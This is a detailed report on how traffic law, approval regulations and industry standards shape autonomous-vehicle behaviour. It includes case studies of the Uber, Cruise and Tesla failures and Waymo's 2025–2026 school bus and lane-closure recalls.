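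The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can still act on bad driving through its recall powers. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the defect can be in software. When a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, it breaks state traffic law, and NHTSA can also treat the behaviour as a defect in the vehicle. NHTSA therefore sets much of the driving standard after something has gone wrong.

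State traffic law is written for human drivers. Until recently, police in California had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice is then reported to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits that driverless cars need. The state can also restrict where a company operates. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, as Hogan reported.

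The same law covers driverless cars that obstruct emergency crews. Officials can send an electronic message that marks out an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave it or stay out. Each car must have a two-way voice link connecting emergency workers to someone at the company, and the department's rules require the company to answer calls from them within 30 seconds. These limits are among the most precise in Californian law for driverless cars, and they concern how fast a company responds to people rather than how its planner drives.

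### Whether the law allows a learned planner

None of the laws and regulations compared here requires a hand-written planner or forbids a learned one. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-vehicle safety, calls the new UN rules "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Regulation 157 defines software as digital data and instructions, which covers both a trained network and a list of rules.

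Some requirements are nevertheless harder for a learned planner to meet. Approval tests are easier to interpret if the car behaves the same way each time. A 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 171 includes a clarification on the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157 and the EU rules also tie approval to identified software versions. A planner that kept learning on the road would soon differ from the version the authority had assessed, so in practice companies have to retrain the planner elsewhere and release an update.

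The EU bans automated vehicles from weighing lives by personal characteristics. Engineers can leave such characteristics out of hand-written rules, and an inspector can confirm that they did. But a network might learn to brake later for some people than for others without anyone intending it, and an inspector could find this only by testing.

Regulators are still working out how to discuss AI. A separate UN group is compiling definitions of terms such as "neural network", and in December 2025 two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted *ADS* (2025), a paper to clarify the draft global regulation's statements on the use of AI.

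### Six behaviours compared

The table's approval column combines UN Regulation 157 with the EU rules for driverless vehicles. The other columns summarise national or state traffic rules, most of which also apply to human drivers. The British entries include advice from the Highway Code, parts of which are not legally binding.

A learned policy may not transfer safely between countries. For example, a policy trained on lawful German driving could learn to pass a stopped school bus at walking pace, which is illegal on most Californian streets.

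| Behaviour | UN and EU approval rules | Germany | Great Britain | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | UN: 1.0 to 1.6 s up to 60 km/h, then national rules. EU: "appropriate" distance | Enough to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | At least 2 s in faster traffic (advice) | Enough for emergency braking; at least 100 m on expressways above 100 km/h | No closer than is "reasonable and prudent" |
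| Red lights | Obey national rules | Stop | Stop | Stop; right turns generally allowed if they don't obstruct others | Stop; right turns then generally allowed |
| School buses | Obey national rules | Pass at walking pace if the bus has stopped with its hazard lights on | Pass slowly and carefully (advice) | Stop behind the bus; on wider roads, also stop in the next lane | Stop while its red lights flash, except when coming the other way on a divided or multi-lane road |
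| Emergency vehicles | Respond as national rules require; UN rules also allow the car to leave its lane to clear a path | Make way at once; form a corridor in motorway queues | Let them pass, while obeying traffic signs (advice) | Give way | Pull over to the right and stop; driverless fleets must also leave or avoid marked emergency areas |
| Merging | Don't make approaching drivers brake harder than 3 m/s² | Motorway traffic has priority | Give priority to motorway traffic (advice) | Don't obstruct vehicles already on the expressway | Move over only when reasonably safe |
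| Courtesy | UN: try not to make others slow down for a lane change. EU: avoid disrupting traffic | Show constant care and mutual consideration | Drive with reasonable consideration for others | Drive safely and in a "civilised" way | Don't impede traffic; on two-lane roads, slow vehicles must let a queue of five or more pass where it is safe to pull off |

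## Industry standards and the model of a competent driver

California law requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance, and the EU's approval rules require an "appropriate" one. A company has to turn those words into requirements it can build to and test. Voluntary industry standards help, mostly by listing questions the company must answer for itself.

### Assumptions about other road users

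A safe following distance depends on an assumption about how hard the car ahead might brake. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that companies must consider in their safety models for a set of common scenes. A safety model here can be a formula, a set of written rules or a runtime check.

The standard deals only with behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". The working group's slides from January 2022, shortly before publication, define this as behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. For a car driving between two other vehicles, the slides of IEEE (2022) give these assumptions:

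| Vehicle | Assumption | Matching RSS parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Brakes no harder than a maximum | b_max |
| Behind | Accelerates no harder than a maximum | a |
| Behind | Brakes at least as hard as a minimum | b_min |
| Behind | Responds within a maximum time | ρ |

The RSS following-distance formula uses the same four quantities. The overlap is unsurprising because Jack Weast of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, chaired the working group. Francesca Favarò of Waymo was acting chair by June 2022, according to an IEEE status report (2022).

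The standard leaves the values open. The slides mention a German regulation that lets engineers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the first worked example of RSS, using 10 m/s² instead of 8 would lengthen the gap from 56.5 metres to 61.5, and either braking value could conform to the standard.

The range is much wider for pedestrians. The working group's literature review found average walking speeds of about 1.5 metres per second at some crossings and a maximum of 12.4 for a running jaywalker, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A pedestrian three metres from the car's path would reach it in two seconds at the lower speed and in a quarter of a second at the higher one. Somebody has to decide which pedestrian speeds are foreseeable. The slides' claim that "only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk" is a strong one for a standard that lists parameters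 without setting their values.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenes and expressed the assumptions as numerical limits. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives ways to choose values for a particular context and update them as a scene develops (IEEE, 2024). IEEE also approved an amendment to the original standard in 2025.

### Preventable and unpreventable collisions

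ISO 34502, which the International Organization for Standardization published in November 2022, covers tests of automated driving on motorways. Before testing, a company has to say what the tests should show. ISO (2022) describes two typical ways to do this. The company can set a maximum rate, such as no critical behaviour in x hours of test driving, where the company or a regulator chooses x. Or it can use a reference driver, requiring the car to prevent any accident that a model of "a competent and careful human driver" would prevent.

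A collision counts as preventable if the driver model avoids it in the same scene, so the car must avoid it too. The car may crash without failing the test if the model also crashes. UN Regulation 157 uses its model drivers in the same way.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the regulation's three types of scene and found that the way testers describe a scene in numbers affects the assessment. The size of the effect varies with the type of scene, the driver model and the test criteria.

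*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses driving data to decide which scenes are foreseeable, then estimates the probability that a skilled driver could not avoid a collision in them. This probability is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but estimating it still requires a model of the skilled driver, and the paper leaves for future work the question of whether its model is appropriate.

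ISO 34502 deliberately excludes most of what is inside the car. For example, it leaves the limits of a machine-learning object classifier to a separate analysis of the system. A regulator can therefore use the same scenes to test a hand-written planner and a learned one. ISO's catalogue lists the 2022 edition as the published version.

### What the standards ask of rules and of learned components

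Companies must apply ISO 34502 together with ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 21448 applies, for example, if the rule for passing the delivery van works exactly as written but checks the opposite lane only for cars and misses a cyclist. It also applies if a network fails to give way to the cyclist because its training data included too few cyclists. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as the car's computer failing while the car is passing the van.

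According to the contents list of ISO (2022), a company identifies hazards, specifies criteria for accepting the remaining risk, and looks for conditions that expose weaknesses in its planning algorithms and sensors. It then modifies the system to deal with them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components. A company has to state what the component must do to be safe, justify the data used to train and test it, and keep checking the component in service. These steps matter less for a hand-written rule, because an engineer can read it. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system, including both AI components and hand-written rules.

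UL 4600 requires a safety case, as the UN's new rules do. The IEEE slides summarize its purpose as "Why you think it's safe". For a hand-written rule, the company might argue that the rule is right and that the code implements it. For a learned policy, it would need to argue from its data and test results. None of these standards specifies how closely a car may follow another.

### A driver who never looks away

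Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or distracted. No real driver meets this standard, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

The difficult part is the response time. In a laboratory, researchers can start a clock when a light comes on. In traffic there is often no clear moment at which to start it, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out, because a car ahead may slow down gradually. Waymo therefore models a response as a change of belief:

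1. The driver starts with an expectation, such as that the car ahead will keep going.
2. Annotators mark when the first surprising evidence appears, and when the evidence against that expectation is complete. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
3. A statistical model, fitted to real crashes and near-crashes, predicts the response time from the ramp-up time.
4. The driver brakes, swerves or does both. Braking builds up to 8.3 m/s² in a little over a quarter of a second.

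The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever gives the best result. A human driver would have to choose without knowing the result, so this makes the benchmark somewhat harder to beat. The annotation can make it easier to beat, because it leaves room for judgement by the company whose car is being tested.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses the NIEON model before it releases software. The software must do at least as well as NIEON across each group of similar scenes, but not in every scene. Good results with cars therefore cannot make up for bad results with cyclists, provided the two are in separate groups. The tests do not weight scenes by how often they occur, so the results do not measure the overall crash rate.

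### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler, Arizona

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and two colleagues, all Waymo employees, compared Waymo's software with NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and 72 were suitable for the simulation.

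In each crash, the researchers replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, no crash happened, because it did not run the red light or drift out of its lane. The harder test was to replace the driver who had to respond. There were 36 such cases, excluding three in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Waymo's software avoided 20 of the 36 collisions through ordinary careful driving, such as keeping to the speed limit or slowing early. Avoiding the other 16 required hard braking or swerving. Waymo's software avoided 12 of these, and NIEON avoided 10. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

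A lead of two crashes in 16 is small, and both happened at junctions where another driver turned across the car's path. In three of the six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, it had not started to brake or swerve before the impact. The injury figures are better evidence for Waymo, because its software did better in all six crashes.

NIEON was not applied to the 20 collisions that careful driving prevented, because it takes over only once a conflict has begun. It starts at whatever speed Waymo's software had chosen. In one reconstruction, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, but NIEON started exactly at the limit, could not slow down in time, and hit the other car slightly harder than the real driver had. Scanlon and colleagues state that the model leaves out caution near blocked views, and that measuring this would take another model.

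### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the fifth car in a queue at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

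The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl was outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the police account in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked rather than queuing. It records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during school drop-off. The investigation will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, and what the car did after the impact.

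Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, based on a "peer-reviewed model" that it does not name. If both braked at 8.3 m/s², the whole difference comes from starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner. This is still a real benefit, since a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

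The objection is that a careful driver might have approached more slowly. A rough calculation suggests that from 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, Waymo's car would have stopped just short of the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph would have required a reduction of only 15² = 225.

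The modelled human driver would have stopped from a little under 10 mph, since the square root of 17² − 14² is about 9.6. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a slower car covers less ground while its driver reacts.

Waymo's car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, slower than many human drivers would have been, but the standard in question is a careful driver. The RSS limits for hidden pedestrians are about 10 mph at five metres and 6 mph at two. Such speeds are easier to justify beside a line of cars dropping off children at school than on an ordinary street.

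Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, might allow a fairer comparison. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it, which Waymo carried out with Delft University of Technology. The simulated driver keeps updating its beliefs about what others will do and chooses its own manoeuvre, without human annotators. Waymo (2026) says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. To answer the objection, the simulation would have to let ReD choose its speed well before the girl appeared.

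Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the model, but they would also need the car's recordings to rerun this collision. The work is not independent of Waymo, which employed four of the researchers and paid for part of Delft's research, according to the preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025).

The NTSB had not determined the cause of the collision when it released its preliminary account in March 2026. Both federal investigations were still open in June, according to Particle News' *Waymo and TU Delft publish Reference Driver to model human precrash behavior*.

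## Crashes and a recall traced to rules that engineers wrote

Three older cases have fuller records than the Santa Monica collision: a fatal Uber crash in 2018, a Tesla recall in 2022, and a Cruise crash in 2023 in which the car dragged a pedestrian. In each case, engineers had written the faulty decision into the software. The companies have since changed or disabled that software.

### Uber, 2018: no rule for crossing mid-block

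At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The woman was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the rules that mattered here:

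- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An "other" object got no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The software might still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.
- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions.

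The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
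| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed |
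| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the software changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no history. After every change but the last, it predicted that she would stay still, and if the class stayed the same for a moment, it assumed she was travelling along the next lane like other traffic. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it predicted that she would move along the car's own lane. It never predicted that she was walking across the road, although a few of her earlier positions would have been enough to show this.

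Uber knew that people crossed roads like this. Its training course taught operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### One second without braking

A separate rule governed emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently.

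The one-second delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded a fifth of a second before the car hit the woman.

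This rule took no account of how severe a collision would be. A rulebook that scores collisions by their energy, as Censi and colleagues suggested, would still have favoured braking. By a rough calculation, the car had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have achieved this. Because braking could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber stopped suppressing braking, allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the severity of an impact, and let braking change by up to 20 m/s² per second. With all three changes, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

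The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it drove the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the same model also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

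Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together. It also changed the software to include jaywalking among pedestrians' possible goals and to keep an object's history when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

### Cruise, 2023: a pull-over after the wrong kind of impact

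On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane beside a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a technical analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later filed with a California regulator. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. If the car had braked at that moment, it would have narrowly missed her. It began to brake only 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

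One-twentieth of a second later, the vehicle started moving again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the procedure the company had written for what the car should do after a collision. The car either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified the collision with the woman as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. If it had classified the collision as frontal, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

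The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule for pulling over. But the edge of that lane had the wrong label on the car's map, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. The software had difficulty classifying the woman, but this made no difference because the collision rule treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This was a sensible precaution that Uber's path prediction lacked.

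Another written rule ended the dragging early. The woman's body was holding the car back, and one rear wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. The car's monitoring software classified this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

### Whether a person would have done better

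The initial collision was probably not preventable by the reference-driver test, because Exponent estimated that a reasonable human driver would likely have hit the woman too. But Exponent found that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Koopman argues that the car should also have behaved differently before the collision. While the woman was walking across its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" needed to protect them. Because the law allows other actions, the violation is less clear than Koopman suggests, but accelerating did leave less time to react.

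The planner also checked whether either the Nissan or the woman would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other. About two seconds before the Nissan struck her, the software's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. A planner that used this information could have slowed the car early.

Koopman mainly criticises the collision rule for letting the car move before anyone could check what had happened. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. A rule that kept the car still until they had checked would not have depended on the location of the impact or on the map. Such a rule would block traffic more often, and Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded Cruise cars influenced the design. But the usual result of wrongly staying put is a delay, which is less serious than the risk of dragging a person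 by wrongly pulling over.

### What Cruise changed

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise reported that a car with the new version would have stayed still in the October crash. The recall filing doesn't explain how the update achieves this. Cruise may have improved the detection of frontal impacts, made the car less willing to pull over, or done both.

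Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles, so road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. A fleet that drove as far as Waymo's had by 2026 would have, on average, between two and 20 such collisions.

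The recall covered only what the car does after a collision. NHTSA had also been looking into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Tesla, 2022: permission to roll through a stop sign

Tesla's recall concerned a rule that worked as its engineers intended. In October 2020, the company released a "rolling stop" feature to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software. This was driver assistance, so a human still had to supervise. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could pass a stop sign without stopping if all of these conditions held:

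1. The feature was switched on in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

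If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" with the feature, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). His claim has some support, because Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and a car braking at 4 m/s² from 5.6 mph stops in less than a metre. Maierhofer and colleagues found that many human drivers in Germany also roll through stop signs.

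But three of the conditions depended on what the car could detect or see, and a full stop gives the sensors and the driver more time to find a cyclist they have missed. Green Car Reports noted that rolling through also breaks the law in most states. In rulebook terms, Tesla had ranked smooth progress above a traffic law under certain conditions, without authority from the legislators who wrote that law.

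Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 vehicles. Starting in early February, it disabled the feature with a software update.

### Finding and changing the rule at fault

The companies needed different repairs because the faults were different. Uber's path prediction left out pedestrians crossing mid-block, so the company had to add that behaviour. Cruise's specification already called for the car to stay still after a frontal collision with a person, but the software misjudged the collision. Tesla's software met its specification, so the company had to change what the specification permitted.

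In all three cases, people could identify the rule and describe the change in a sentence or two. This is much harder with a learned policy, as Sisask and colleagues found with stop signs. If an end-to-end network learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs, engineers would have no list of seven conditions to delete and would have to retrain the network or add a check.

Knowing which rule failed is only a partial safeguard. Uber and Cruise both reported that their revised software would have handled the original crash correctly, but engineers who already know what happened in a crash can make a change that works for that scene and fails in others. Uber also tested its new braking rules at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so its report of no increase in false alarms is weak evidence about faster roads.

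Writing the rules down did not prevent the harm either. Uber had technical reasons for suppressing braking and for switching off Volvo's system. An engineer reviewing these decisions one at a time could easily miss the danger, which came from how they combined with the discarded tracking history and a distracted operator. Tesla's rule was easy to understand, but it was in use for 15 months before the recall.

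Investigators can trace a crash to a written rule more easily than to a learned policy, so crashes that involve written rules are more likely to get a clear explanation. These cases are therefore not evidence that written rules cause more crashes than learned policies.

### Failings outside the software

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

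The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The division testing the cars had no dedicated safety manager, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators. A few months before the crash, the division had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The software relied on the operator to handle emergencies, so these decisions weakened the main protection against the software's known limits. Arizona's lax oversight of testing also contributed, as did the actions of the pedestrian, who may have been under the influence of drugs.

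Cruise's worst organisational failings came after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, but its representatives did not mention it in most of those meetings. They relied instead on a video, which some officials probably could not see properly because of poor internet connections. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

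The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that staff had meant to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that General Motors was also the firm's client and that the firm's report does not cover discussions inside GM. Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, including much of its description of the collision rule. Koopman therefore advises readers to assume that both documents put Cruise in the best possible light.

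## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: school buses, closed lanes and police signals

Investigators traced the Uber, Cruise and Tesla failures to decisions that engineers had written into the software. Waymo's recalls are harder to trace, because its cars combine learned and hand-written software and its recall filings give little detail about either. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed at least five recalls with NHTSA over how its driverless cars drove.

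The table sorts the failures and one remote assistant's mistake by what went wrong. In a priority failure, the car had the information it needed but gave priority to the wrong consideration. In a recognition failure, it lacked some of that information. "Human advice" means a person gave the car false information, and "operating limits" means Waymo let cars drive in conditions they could not yet handle. Waymo doesn't use these categories, so the sorting is partly interpretive.

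| Failure | Recall | Type | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped for school buses, then drove on (autumn 2025) | 25E084 | Priority, after a change in prediction | Software update |
| A car passed a school bus in Austin (January 2026) | None of its own | Human advice | Not stated |
| A car drove on into a flooded lane (April 2026) | 26E026 | Operating limits | Tighter limits while it developed a final fix |
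| Cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix (April 2026) | 26E035 | Recognition | Software update and operational changes |
| Cars drove between cones near San Francisco (May 2026) | 26E035 | Priority, recognition or both | The same update and changes |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes (October and November 2026) | 26E086 | Probably recognition | No freeway driving; final fix pending |
| A car lost sight of an officer directing traffic (2026) | Separate recall, November 2026 | Recognition | Software update |

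### Why the cars stopped and then drove on

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the feature was already in the software before the trouble began. Waymo then issued a new driverless release on 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's description gives this sequence:

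1. A school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and the car stopped or began to stop.
2. Using the new prediction method, the system sometimes concluded that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature then called for the car to get out of the way.
4. Getting out of the way took precedence over waiting, so the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

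In rulebook terms, two requirements conflicted and the wrong one ranked higher. The next table shows how this ranking could have gone unnoticed, assuming it was the same before August.

| Software | Does waiting seem to impede the bus? | Higher priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | No | Not impeding | The car waits |
| August release | Sometimes | Not impeding | The car sometimes drives on |
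| November update | Sometimes | Waiting for the bus | The car waits |

The order of the two requirements made no difference as long as waiting did not seem to impede anyone, so the older software could have passed every school bus test with the order wrong. A review of the August changes could have missed the problem too, because those changes did not include the feature that made the car drive on.

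The filing doesn't state whether the predictor was learned. It probably was, because Waymo's public descriptions of its system say that a trained component predicts other road users' movements. But those descriptions don't specifically cover the August release, and a change to the "method" could also mean new code for interpreting the predictions. Waymo also doesn't explain whether engineers wrote the feature meant to prevent impeding as an explicit rule.

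Waymo's update made its cars prioritise waiting for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a better repair than restoring the old predictions, because a later change in prediction should not bring back the same conflict. The cars must still detect that the signals are active for this priority to apply.

### From the first event to the recall

The first event that Waymo links to the fault took place on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it by monitoring its own fleet. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. The filing doesn't give the location of its first event, so the Atlanta incident may be a separate one.

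NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta manoeuvre. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped at first. It then turned briefly right to clear the corner of the bus, crossed in front of it, past the arm that swings out to keep children away from the front bumper, and drove away past the bus's left side. Children were getting off nearby. Waymo's explanation fits this scene well, since a car stopped across the front of a bus would block it.

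In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing extended stop arms more often, and found the fault. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to issue an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo rolled it out between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The company knew of no collisions connected with the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November. The last citation came during the rollout, so the car involved may not yet have had the update.

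School districts counted more violations than that. Austin's had documented 19 by the time NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of the district's cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). Atlanta's public schools recorded another six violations.

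These totals are compatible with Waymo's count of 12 citations, because a bus camera can record a violation that never leads to a citation, and Waymo counted only the citations it connected with this fault. There may also have been other faults, since the same release contained other improvements to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, and Waymo doesn't list them.

Waymo believed that the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

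### A correct stop and a wrong answer

A remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer in the January incident in Austin, which happened after Waymo had updated the whole fleet. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the lane beside the Waymo car.

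The Waymo car sent the assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by the human driver behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no crashes.

The car's first decision was right, and the November repair would not have prevented its second decision. The repair gives waiting priority over getting out of the way when a school bus has active signals. If the car accepted that there were no active signals, that priority no longer applied. Waymo has said that its software can reject an assistant's answer, but the preliminary account doesn't explain why the car accepted this one or what its cameras had detected.

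A stricter design could require stronger evidence to leave than to stay, because leaving too early can put a child in danger, while waiting too long behind a bus delays traffic. Before leaving, the car could need further confirmation, such as a second assistant's answer or its own observation that the arms had folded back. It would then wait longer at every stop where it had to ask.

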